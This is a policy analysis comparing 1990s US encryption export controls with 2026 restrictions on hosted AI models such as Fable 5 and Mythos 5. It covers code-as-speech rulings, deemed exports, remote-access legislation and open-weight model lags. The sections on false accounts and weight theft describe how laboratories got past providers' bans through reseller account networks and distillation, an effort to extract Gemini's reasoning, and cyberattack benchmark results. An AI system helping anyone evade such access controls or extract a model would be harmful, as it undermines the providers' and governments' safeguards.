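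In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states voted two to one to uphold the trial judge's ruling against the encryption export rules. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. A licensing scheme for speech needs firm deadlines, clear standards and quick review by a court. The encryption rules let officials refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, with no binding deadline and no court review. The majority described its ruling as narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it took no position on compiled programs, which people can hardly read. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for controlling computers, even though scholars occasionally used it to exchange ideas.

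The 1999 ruling in *Bernstein*, which people often cite for the rule that code is speech, no longer binds any court. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion that September when it agreed to rehear the case. The January 2000 rules came out before the rehearing, and the case went back to Patel. She dismissed it in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the disputed rules against Bernstein's work, and told him he could come back if the government made a concrete threat to enforce them.

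*Junger v. Daley* is the appellate ruling that still stands. Peter Junger taught a course on computers and law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to put some encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook freely, but that he needed a licence to export most of the programs in electronic form. A district judge sided with the department in 1998, finding source code too functional to count as protected expression. The appeals court reversed that decision in April 2000, comparing source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

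Junger could still have lost. The court said that because source code also tells a computer what to do, the government may regulate it under intermediate scrutiny, which requires officials to show that the harm they fear is real, that the rule will reduce it directly and materially, and that the rule restricts no more speech than it needs to. The court sent the case back for a decision under the new export rules, and no judge ever applied this standard to encryption. In 2001 another appeals court applied a similar standard to a program that unlocked DVDs. It agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did.

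### Weights, answers and access to a service

Neither *Bernstein* nor *Junger* settles the status of model weights, because both courts relied on the fact that programmers read source code. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in *Lawfare* in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights, because people do not use them to communicate with each other. Weights seem closer to compiled programs, on which the *Bernstein* majority took no position. A researcher could reply that publishing the weights is the only way to let colleagues check a result or study how the model works, and that *Junger* compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read either. That comparison is limited, because nobody can make sense of a trillion numbers by reading them, as a trained musician can with a score.

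A model's answers are readable, and when an answer is a program, it is source code of the kind *Junger* protects. The dispute is over whose speech it is. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally covers such output, partly because users have a right to receive information and to use tools in creating their own speech. Peter Salib argued the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). The developer does not choose what a model writes in reply to a particular request, so in his view the reply does not communicate anything the developer meant to say. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, though other judges may well disagree.

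Access to a hosted service is even further from the 1990s cases. The government would say it was regulating a commercial service, and a user would say the government had cut off a source of information. The user's location also matters, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, whereas foreigners living in the United States do. An order based on nationality is therefore easier to defend when applied to a Canadian in Toronto than to a Canadian in Chicago. An American provider could still claim its own right to speak to either.

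*Junger* would apply more directly to a ban on code generation than to a limit on weights or access, because the ban would cover source code. The government would then have to show that the ban directly reduced a real harm, which would be difficult if foreigners could get equally good programs from a model they had downloaded.

### Foreign staff and foreign customers

Officials designed the deemed export rule for people like visiting engineers, who might take know-how home. AI companies are particularly exposed to it because much of their technical staff is foreign. Just Security points out that these employees often work with internal models that don't yet have safeguards and may be more capable than the public ones. If a foreign employee obtained controlled information from such a model, the company could be in breach of export law.

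Universities and defence companies handle this risk with technology control plans, which typically include screening staff, logging what they do, restricting access to certain rooms or systems, and conducting regular audits. Just Security argues that AI companies could adapt such plans and keep their foreign staff. These plans take time to prepare, and Anthropic had no time to do so before Lutnick's June letter shut out its foreign engineers along with its customers.

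The rule on deemed exports fit customers less well than engineers. It covers technology and source code but not compiled programs. An engineer who works on the training code or can inspect the weights plausibly receives technology or source code, but a customer in Chicago who asks Fable 5 to improve a cover letter sees neither the code nor the weights.

Anthropic knew which of its employees were foreign, because American employers have to check that new staff may work in the country, but it had no such records for the public. A provider can estimate a customer's location from an internet address, a payment card or a phone number, and although people can disguise all three, most do not. None of these shows nationality. Even a passport would not show whether a customer counts as a foreign person, because the EAR exclude lawful permanent residents and people granted asylum. Of two Canadians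 working in Chicago, one a permanent resident and the other on a temporary visa, only the second would need a licence.

Business customers make a border harder to enforce. An American company may hold the account while its employees, contractors or own customers use the model through it. A provider that asked only about the account holder would not learn who those users are.

The penalties discourage a company from making its best guess. Just Security explains that civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company can be liable without being careless, and a user's jailbreak does not automatically relieve the provider of responsibility. The 1996 website rule described sufficient precautions, but published accounts of Lutnick's letter mention no such standard.

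### Whether remote use is an export

It is unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. BIS said in three advisory opinions that supplying cloud computing generally is not an export. The first, in 2009, concerned customers who rent computing power. In 2011 BIS added that a cloud company is not the exporter of its customers' data merely because foreign technicians run its machines. The 2014 opinion concerned software that customers use over the internet without downloading. BIS reasoned in all three that export law covers the transfer of goods, software and technology, and that in these cases the controlled item stays where it is.

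This fits a hosted model rather well, since the weights stay on the provider's servers and only an answer crosses the border. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that Lutnick's letter referred to the "sending or taking of the model out of the United States" and says it is unclear whether that includes remote use. Anthropic shut down the service itself, so it evidently read the letter broadly, but a company facing criminal penalties has good reason to do that even if its lawyers doubt that reading.

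The government could reply that advisory opinions do not bind it forever. Export law also restricts services that Americans perform for foreign military intelligence, which was one of the concerns the letter cited. That restriction might cover an account run by Chinese military intelligence, but it is a poor basis for cutting off a user such as a British hospital.

Congress has been working on a clearer legal power to control remote access, mainly to rented AI chips. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies can rent the same chips in other countries. If reports cited by IAPS are right, renting raises China's supply of advanced computing power by about 60%. An earlier bill on remote access passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according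 to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The announcement of the Senate version, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025), acknowledges that the 2018 export law does not explicitly address remote access.

The act's wording will decide whether it covers AI models as well as chips. Cloud companies sell bare computing power, managed platforms on which customers build their own systems, and finished software. Fable 5 is closest to finished software.

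| Version | Cloud services it covers | Whether it would cover use of a hosted model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House | Broad wording that seems to include finished software | Probably |
| Senate | Bare computing power only | Probably not |
| Senate, as IAPS would amend it | Managed platforms too, including services for training or operating AI models | Arguable |

The Senate version also covers only people and organisations tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, so it could not support an order against every foreigner. IAPS warns that including finished software would give officials sweeping power over ordinary online services, but says it could also define the limits of their powers, so that they would not have to stretch other laws. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that industry groups and foreign governments are wary of the bill. As of mid-November, only the House had passed it, and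 it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

BIS has acted on rented chips without waiting for Congress. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that a November 2026 BIS rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China and Russia to identify their end users. The rule also adds licence requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS appears to be reaching remote users through chip sales, which it can clearly control because chips are physical goods. This approach works poorly for an American model running in an American data centre, because no chip has to leave the country.

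### Legion LegalTech v. United States

A lawsuit by Legion LegalTech could have tested all this. The San Jose company makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It relied on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it sued the federal government in Washington, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement in the meantime. Anthropic did not join the suit.

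According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the 2018 export law and the law on emergency economic powers, and that it violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* adds that Legion said no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. That was probably its best argument, given the three advisory opinions.

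The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act was weaker, because the 2018 law exempts export-control decisions from most of that act. Legion would have had to persuade the judge that the order was so far outside the law that the exemption did not apply. Karn faced a similar obstacle thirty years earlier, when a statute barred courts from reviewing the State Department's decisions about what counted as a munition. Courts can hear constitutional claims despite such bars, which is one reason the encryption cases became arguments about free speech. The published summaries of Legion's complaint mention no speech claim.

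The court never ruled. Legion dropped the suit after the government lifted the restrictions, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The government had also relaxed its encryption rules before the courts finished with the Karn, Bernstein and Junger cases. In Legion's case, the government took a week to lift the restrictions, so the next company to receive such a letter will know little more than Anthropic did about whether it is legal.

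### False accounts and distillation

A foreign laboratory can imitate a hosted model by training its own model on the hosted model's answers, a method called distillation. American AI companies do not offer their services in China, and China also blocks them, so a Chinese laboratory has to hide its location to do this.

Anthropic published the most detailed figures in February 2026. It accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said the abilities they targeted included coding. The same month, Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning.

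Anthropic's totals average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a month or two. A limit strict enough to stop such an account would also stop many honest customers. The provider has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or thousands of similar requests, and the people running the accounts can make these harder to detect. Anthropic said the laboratories bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts and mix distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

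These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and they do not establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from Claude. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a tiny part of a large model's training data. The accusations do establish that Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers failed to keep out organised ones, and that Anthropic could eventually detect them. During MiniMax's campaign, Anthropic released a new model and saw MiniMax switch nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

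Export law is badly suited to distillation because few of the individual answers a model gives would need a licence. An explanation of how to sort a list is harmless, but a million similarly harmless answers can together transfer much of a capability abroad. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a commission that advises Congress on China that it is unclear whether American laws on computer intrusion, copyright or economic espionage prohibit distillation. Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, said a Senate bill introduced that April might make it explicitly illegal but might be too weak to deter it. A provider's contract forbids distillation, but a contract claim against a laboratory in Beijing is worth little.

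Providers can also use technical defenses against copying. Lohn mentions that some Anthropic source code that leaked in the spring of 2026 contained a routine meant to spoil any model trained to copy the company's product.

### Theft of the weights

Stealing a model's weights lets a rival run the model without safeguards. Lohn thinks China's motives for doing this used to be limited but are growing, in part because the best models have become useful for hacking. He suggests that restricting access also adds to the motive. Outsiders could not try Mythos, so if China wanted to know what it could do, "they have to steal it". The companies also hold lists of thousands of unrepaired flaws, which are worth stealing in their own right.

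A restriction can therefore lead people who would have been customers to steal a model instead. This does not mean that providers should open their models to everyone, since theft is much harder than signing up for an account and most people who want a model cannot attempt it. But the more a government relies on keeping weights secret, the more it depends on the security of a few companies. Lohn describes these companies as relative upstarts with little experience of sophisticated espionage. He recommends binding federal security standards for the largest developers, who can afford them, and suggests that Congress demand security assurances before it helps the industry with energy or construction.

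An employee or partner can also leak the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but this had little lasting effect, just as the investigation of Zimmermann had little lasting effect on PGP. The restrictions on Mythos 5 avoid this risk because approved partners use the service without receiving the weights.

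People carry knowledge across borders too. Lohn describes Chinese programmes that recruit AI researchers from abroad, and advises the United States to become more welcoming so that researchers stay. An order that bars foreign engineers from using their own employer's models works against that goal, even if it lasts only two weeks.

### Where the border holds

A provider can enforce much of a border around a hosted model. It can refuse service to a whole country, which keeps out most people there because few will buy a foreign phone number or hire a reseller. It can restrict a powerful model to organisations it has checked by name. It can also cut off everyone within hours, which is the most important difference from the encryption controls.

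A border based on nationality is much weaker than one based on location, at least for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Enforcing it properly would mean checking every user's identity papers, including Americans', and the people it was meant to stop would be the most willing to use someone else's. The Next Web reports that in June the order also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models. A rule based on location and named organisations would have been easier to obey and could have let an ally's testers keep their access.

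Even when a service is well guarded, any permitted user in the United States can copy an answer into an email. This hardly matters if the government's aim is to stop foreigners from using an agent to attack thousands of systems, because that takes continuous access. It would matter a great deal for a ban on code generation, since the valuable thing is the program the model writes. An American could generate the program and send it to a colleague in Toronto, or publish it. Stopping that would mean policing the movement of ordinary source code, which is harder than anything the government attempted against PGP and would be the policy most likely to lead courts to revisit *Junger*.

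Once a model's weights are public, no provider can keep them within a border. The U.S. government could punish an American company for publishing them, which might deter the next release, but American export law has little power over a model that a Chinese company trained and published.

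## How fast equivalents appear abroad and in the open

A restriction on one country's suppliers works only until someone else offers an equivalent. In the encryption dispute, both sides used counts of foreign products to argue about whether equivalents were already available. For AI, researchers can estimate how many months open models take to match closed ones by testing both on the same tasks.

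### Two surveys of foreign encryption

Trusted Information Systems kept adding to its list of encryption products, and by December 1997 it had found 656 from 29 countries outside the United States. In early 1999, researchers at George Washington University updated the foreign part of the list by posting a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, going through trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searching the web (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*). The updated list had 805 products from 35 countries. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104.

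At least 167 of these products used a cipher stronger than DES. For 1999, this number is more useful than the total because private groups could already break DES within a day, and many of the other products still relied on it.

Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. The survey named every product, so officials could have checked the list, but quality was harder to check. The survey rated foreign and American products as comparable on average, but it quoted a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA which found that customers could not tell how strong a product was. A foreign program labeled "DES" could therefore take sales from an American one even if its encryption was badly made. Such a program hurt American companies but did the NSA little harm, so counting products by their labels gives better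 evidence of the harm to business than to intelligence gathering.

The count also does not show how many people used each product. The survey's example of Brokat, a German company, is more informative about use than the total. Brokat started by selling banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a committee that advised the Commerce Department.

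Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the 1999 survey when governments were considering whether to require back doors in encryption. They asked readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter to suggest products, then searched Wikipedia, app stores and the code-sharing site GitHub. They found 865 products from 55 countries, including 546 from outside the United States. Very few products from the 1999 list appeared on the new one.

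The foreign total was lower in 2016 than in 1999, although far more people were using encryption by then. Both surveys described their totals as minimums, so the difference is weak evidence about growth. The totals also count every product equally. The 2016 list includes both an Algerian programmer's cipher library for Arduino hobby circuit boards and OpenSSL, which encrypted a large share of the world's web traffic. Schneier and colleagues judged quality from marketing material, which can show only that foreign companies advertised the same ciphers as US companies. Their better evidence is that the US government had chosen foreign designs for its two most recent encryption standards.

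They also write that the 1999 survey showed the controls had done nothing to reduce the availability of encryption around the world. A count of products cannot show that, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the controls. The U.S. Department of Commerce reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2001. It accepted that more countries could make sophisticated encryption, but argued that controls could still be very effective because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography. The department was defending its own remaining rules, but market share was a better guide than the number of products to what most people would use.

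### Strong encryption from Australia

The most important foreign substitutes were free components that programmers could build into other software. In an early case, most American sites distributed Kerberos, an identity-checking program, without its encryption code. Programmers abroad put the encryption back, using a free DES library by Eric Young, an Australian.

In 1995 Eric Young and Tim Hudson, working in Brisbane, wrote SSLeay, a free library for SSL, the method Netscape had designed for encrypting web connections. Netscape had published the specification, so Young and Hudson could write their own version without exporting anything from the United States. They also let companies use it in commercial products. Ben Laurie, a British programmer, soon used SSLeay to add strong encryption to Apache, a popular American web server that was distributed without encryption.

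Apache was easy to change because its source code was public, but products with secret source code were harder to change. The export rules also covered programs that contained no encryption but were designed to have it added, so an American company could not leave that step to foreigners. One way around this was SafePassage, a program written outside the United States that ran on the user's computer. It took weakly encrypted traffic from an export-grade browser and re-encrypted it with a 128-bit key before sending it to the website.

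In March 1998 Netscape published the source code of its browser, after removing the encryption and the parts of the program that called it. A group of mostly Australian programmers restored strong encryption with SSLeay in less than a day. Americans had to be careful about joining in, because the rules also restricted helping foreigners develop encryption. *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* (Hecker, 2000) is a guide for American developers and businesses that wanted to take part in such projects or fund them.

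Programmers outside the United States also wrote widely used encryption software. Tatu Ylönen, a Finnish researcher, wrote SSH in 1995 to protect logins to remote computers after someone stole passwords on his university's network. Werner Koch in Germany wrote GnuPG, a free replacement for PGP. When an American company hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, the Australian developers of the encryption library SSLeay, other programmers continued the project under the name OpenSSL.

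Free libraries mainly helped people who ran servers or wrote software, because customers with unmodified export-grade browsers still got 40-bit connections. This fits the earlier evidence that the controls delayed ordinary use much more than expert use.

### About three months behind in general ability

The usual way to measure how far an open-weight AI model lags behind closed ones is to find the first closed model that reached its test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

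The measured lag depends on the date, because it grows by a day each day and drops when someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days passed while no open-weight model overtook it. Raschka counts only public models, so open-weight models are probably further behind the leading companies' private ones.

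Other measures mostly give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of four months since January 2026 on Epoch's general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need, and finds a lag of about 4.4 months.

The estimated lag depends more on the choice of tests than on the choice of index. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, or tune their models for that kind of question. Three months is therefore probably too low an estimate for work that doesn't resemble a well-known test.

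It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. In June, Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) extended a line through the gap on one popular index, which would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin did not believe this projection, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days by Raschka's measure.

### Six to seven months behind in hacking

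Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. On 16 October, Epoch AI estimated the lag at 6 to 7 months. The best open-weight model in its estimate was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, since Moonshot had not yet published the weights of K3.1 Pro. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a lag of 4 to 7 months for models released up to June, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of 4 months on 70 short tasks and 7 months on long attacks on simulated networks. AISI regards the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

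If closed models improve quickly for six months, an open model six months behind is much worse, so the lag alone does not show how large the difference in ability is. The best evidence on the size of that difference comes from July, when British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking, and with the strongest closed American models. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the closed models' average score on the first test.

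| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws used to run any code the model chose, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives a model a vulnerable version of V8, part of the Chrome browser, along with the fix. The model then has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for partial progress, such as crashing the program or reading its memory, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without completing any attack. The second row matters more to an attacker, since a crash is much less useful than control of the computer.

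The testers call the assessment preliminary. They estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than their estimates for other models. The closed models ran without their safeguards, and the simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. But the attack that Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts would take an expert about 20 hours.

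A month before the assessment, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had closed the gap. The July results suggest that this claim was premature for the most serious attacks. It was less premature by the end of October, when Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned repairs to Firefox into working attacks on six releases. Firefox's developers had published the repairs but not yet sent them to users, and each attack cost about $1,000 to develop. This test differed from ExploitBench, so the two results don't measure progress exactly. The October result does show that an open-weight model can now produce complete attacks on a major browser if it starts from the repair.

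Open-weight models can also be cheap enough that repeated attempts make up for some of their weakness. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one run of the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

### One programmer or a computing cluster

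Writing SSLeay took two skilled people, a published specification and ordinary computers. Thousands of people in dozens of countries could have done something similar, so no government could have stopped it by persuading a few companies.

Training a leading AI model requires large amounts of computing power and data, as well as specialised staff. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Gomes cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%. If countries could get equivalents only by training their own models, most of the world would wait much longer than three months.

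Published weights remove this barrier for everyone except the publisher. Once Moonshot has paid to train a model and published its weights, a company in Brazil or Kenya can run it on rented computers or pay someone else to run it. Whether the capability spreads therefore depends on whether at least one capable developer publishes its weights. For the models measured in 2026, those developers have mostly been Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek in China, with Amazon now some months behind them.

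Open equivalents of AI models appear almost as fast as free encryption software spread, but they depend on far fewer people. If Young and Hudson had stopped working on SSLeay, their free encryption library, in 1996, somebody else could have written a replacement in a few months. No group of volunteers could train a successor to an open model like Kimi if the three or four AI companies that publish such models stopped doing so.

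### What chip controls could add

A rough calculation shows how a shortage of computing power might affect the lag. Suppose that training budgets grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, and that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every eight months. Together these improve what a developer can achieve by a factor of about 7 each year. A rival with 1/r of the leader's computing power, growing at the same rate, would then match the leader's present model after

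ln r / ln 7 years.

| Rival's computing power compared with the leader's | Expected lag |
| --- | --- |
| One half | 4 months |
| One fifth | 10 months |
| One tenth | 14 months |

The measured lag is three to seven months, shorter than the ten months suggested by China's share of the world's computing power, which is about one fifth of America's. National totals are a poor guide to how much computing power one company uses for one model, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. But the difference may also mean that followers save effort by copying what works. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes that model as the result of scaling up known methods, in contrast to DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025, which came from changing direction unusually quickly.

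On these assumptions, chip controls that halved the rival's relative computing power would delay it by about four more months, a substantial gain for a government trying to give defenders more time. That would be hard to achieve, though, since DeepSeek built R1 while the United States was already restricting chip exports to China. The controls would also delay every other ability of the rival's models, including translation and medical advice.

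Restrictions on copying might be more selective. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at exploits. A model trained on a closed model's answers will learn less about subjects the closed model refuses to discuss. If this explanation is right, safeguards on American models lengthen the lag in hacking without affecting other abilities much. But the evidence is thin, and Moonshot later found that K3.1 Pro became much better at exploits through its own further training.

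### Whether developers will keep publishing

If China stopped its companies from publishing weights, that would probably affect the lag more than tighter chip controls would. China's October proposal on malware-generating AI and the reports of wider limits on its most advanced models suggest a move towards tighter control, but Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro in November.

If all Chinese releases had stopped on 3 December, the lag would have kept growing until another publisher released a better model than K3.1 Pro. Amazon would have been an obvious candidate, but its Ergo model was 175 days behind when the weights came out on 1 December. If Amazon's later models were equally far behind, the lag would be roughly six months at each release, two to three times the recent Chinese figure.

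That assumes Washington lets American companies publish. Mozilla writes that a major American laboratory returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, and that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. A later government could decide differently, particularly if attackers used an American open-weight model in a serious incident.

The companies could also stop publishing weights without being ordered to. Publishing weights helps a company that is behind win users from the leaders, so it has less reason to publish as it catches up. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value in July 2026 at about $65 billion. Investors who paid more than 600 times its annual revenue may eventually want it to sell something that customers cannot download. There is little sign of this yet, as Z.ai followed GLM-5.2 with the open-weight GLM-5.3.

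Moonshot published K3.1 Pro with reduced hacking ability, which it says is behind that of closed models at least three months old. If other developers treated this lag as a rule, defenders could count on a minimum delay before new hacking abilities appeared in published models. At present it is one company's description of one release, and a competitor that ignores the limit gains attention.

### The lag in code generation

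The most careful published comparison of code generation comes from CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2, which uses two coding tests. In SWE-Bench Verified, whose questions anyone can download, models must fix problems that users reported in open-source projects. PortBench, which CAISI made and has not published, tests whether they can rewrite a working program in a different programming language.

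| Model | Weights | SWE-Bench Verified | PortBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 89.6% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 was 6 to 14 percentage points behind the closed models on the public test and 19 to 38 points behind on the private one. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on its private test. A government that relied on developers' own scores would underestimate how much foreigners lose when they cannot use the best closed models.

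Open-weight models have improved since then. Willison reports that in October, K3.1 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on Moonshot's own benchmarks, which include coding tests, and that Moonshot charged half the price of Opus 5.5. CAISI's private test might again show a larger gap.

The gap between open and closed models may not matter to most customers. Mozilla finds that both can do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, and that closed models do better on longer ones. Most everyday programming requests, such as a booking form or a sales report, would take far less time than that. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, compared using a leading model for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods" in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

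A ban on code generation by American models would therefore not have delayed foreigners at all in ordinary programming in December 2026. On the most difficult projects, they would have lost at least three months of progress, and perhaps considerably more if private tests are the better guide. Changing models is also easier than changing encryption was. Willison tried K3.1 Pro by entering Moonshot's web address and the new model's name in a tool he already used for other models. A user in 1996 who wanted stronger encryption often had to find another program and persuade the person at the other end to install it too.

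## What restriction costs the country that imposes it

When foreign customers can find an equivalent elsewhere, the restricting country loses their business and its influence over what they use. Industry's warnings about lost markets probably did more than anything else to end the encryption controls, yet American software companies continued to lead the world. Either the companies had exaggerated the danger or the government ended the controls in time. Restriction also does harm that doesn't show up in sales figures, such as lost trust and weak software that stays in use long after the rule is gone.

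### Loss estimates from the 1990s

Most of the well-known cost figures came from trade groups that wanted the controls lifted. The National Research Council collected the main ones in 1996, and the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, added a larger one in 1998.

| Estimate | Who produced or cited it | Period | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $160 million | Software Publishers Association, citing a survey by the National Computer Security Association | 1993 | Known losses |
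| $6–9 billion | Business Software Alliance | 1993 | Revenue at risk because companies could not export general software with DES or similar ciphers |
| $3–6 billion a year | Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer makers | 2000 (forecast) | Possible losses on encryption products |
| $30–60 billion a year | The same group | 2000 (forecast) | Possible losses on the computer systems sold with them |
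| $35–95 billion | Economic Strategy Institute | Five years from 1998 (forecast) | Losses caused by the export controls |

Only the first figure covers losses that companies had already noticed. The Business Software Alliance's figure for the same year is roughly 40 to 55 times as large because it covers revenue that companies might lose. Ray Ozzie, who presented it to Congress, ran the company that developed Lotus Notes, a program for office teams. The controls hurt the program's foreign sales.

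The numbers also changed meaning as people repeated them. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* said American makers of encryption products might lose up to $60 billion of sales by 2000 because of the controls. That figure was probably the top of the computer makers' range for whole computer systems. Encryption manufacturers could hardly have lost that much, since Washington Technology's *Lotus Breaks Cryptography Coalition* (1996) put expected worldwide demand for encryption products that year at $1.8 billion.

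The Economic Strategy Institute's forecast is hard to check, but one part can be compared with a government estimate. According to a news item that McCullagh (1998) circulated as *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, the institute expected a key escrow system to raise the five-year loss from $96 billion to $140 billion, an increase of nearly $9 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that compulsory escrow would cost consumers between $200 million and $2 billion a year. The two estimates may not cover the same costs, but the difference is large enough to make the institute's other figures look high too.

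The country also usually loses less than the value of the lost sales, because a company that sells less abroad spends less on production and its staff can do other work. The difference is smaller for packaged software than for most goods, because an extra copy costs almost nothing to make, so most of the price of a lost sale is lost profit.

### What counts as a lost sale

The National Research Council declined to choose among the estimates. It could not determine the size of the affected market "to within a factor of more than 100". The market was worth a few hundred million dollars a year if it included only products that people bought for security, and many tens of billions if it included all hardware and software that might contain encryption.

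The Council's examples show why companies could not just add up the sales they lost to export controls. An American company might decline to bid on a foreign project because it knew the licence would come too late. It might offer 40-bit encryption and be rejected. It might lose to a foreign bidder without learning why. Or it might never be invited to bid, perhaps because the customer wanted to avoid American licensing or because American prices were too high. Only the rejection of 40-bit encryption gives the company clear evidence that the controls lost it the sale.

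The value of sales lost to encryption export controls is debatable. If a bank rejects a million-dollar office system because its encryption is weak, the seller loses a million dollars, although encryption is only a small part of what the system does. National security officials thought the companies considerably overstated their losses. But the Software Publishers Association did give the Council specific cases, including a company that lost a third of its revenue because it could not sell DES-based encryption to a foreign firm.

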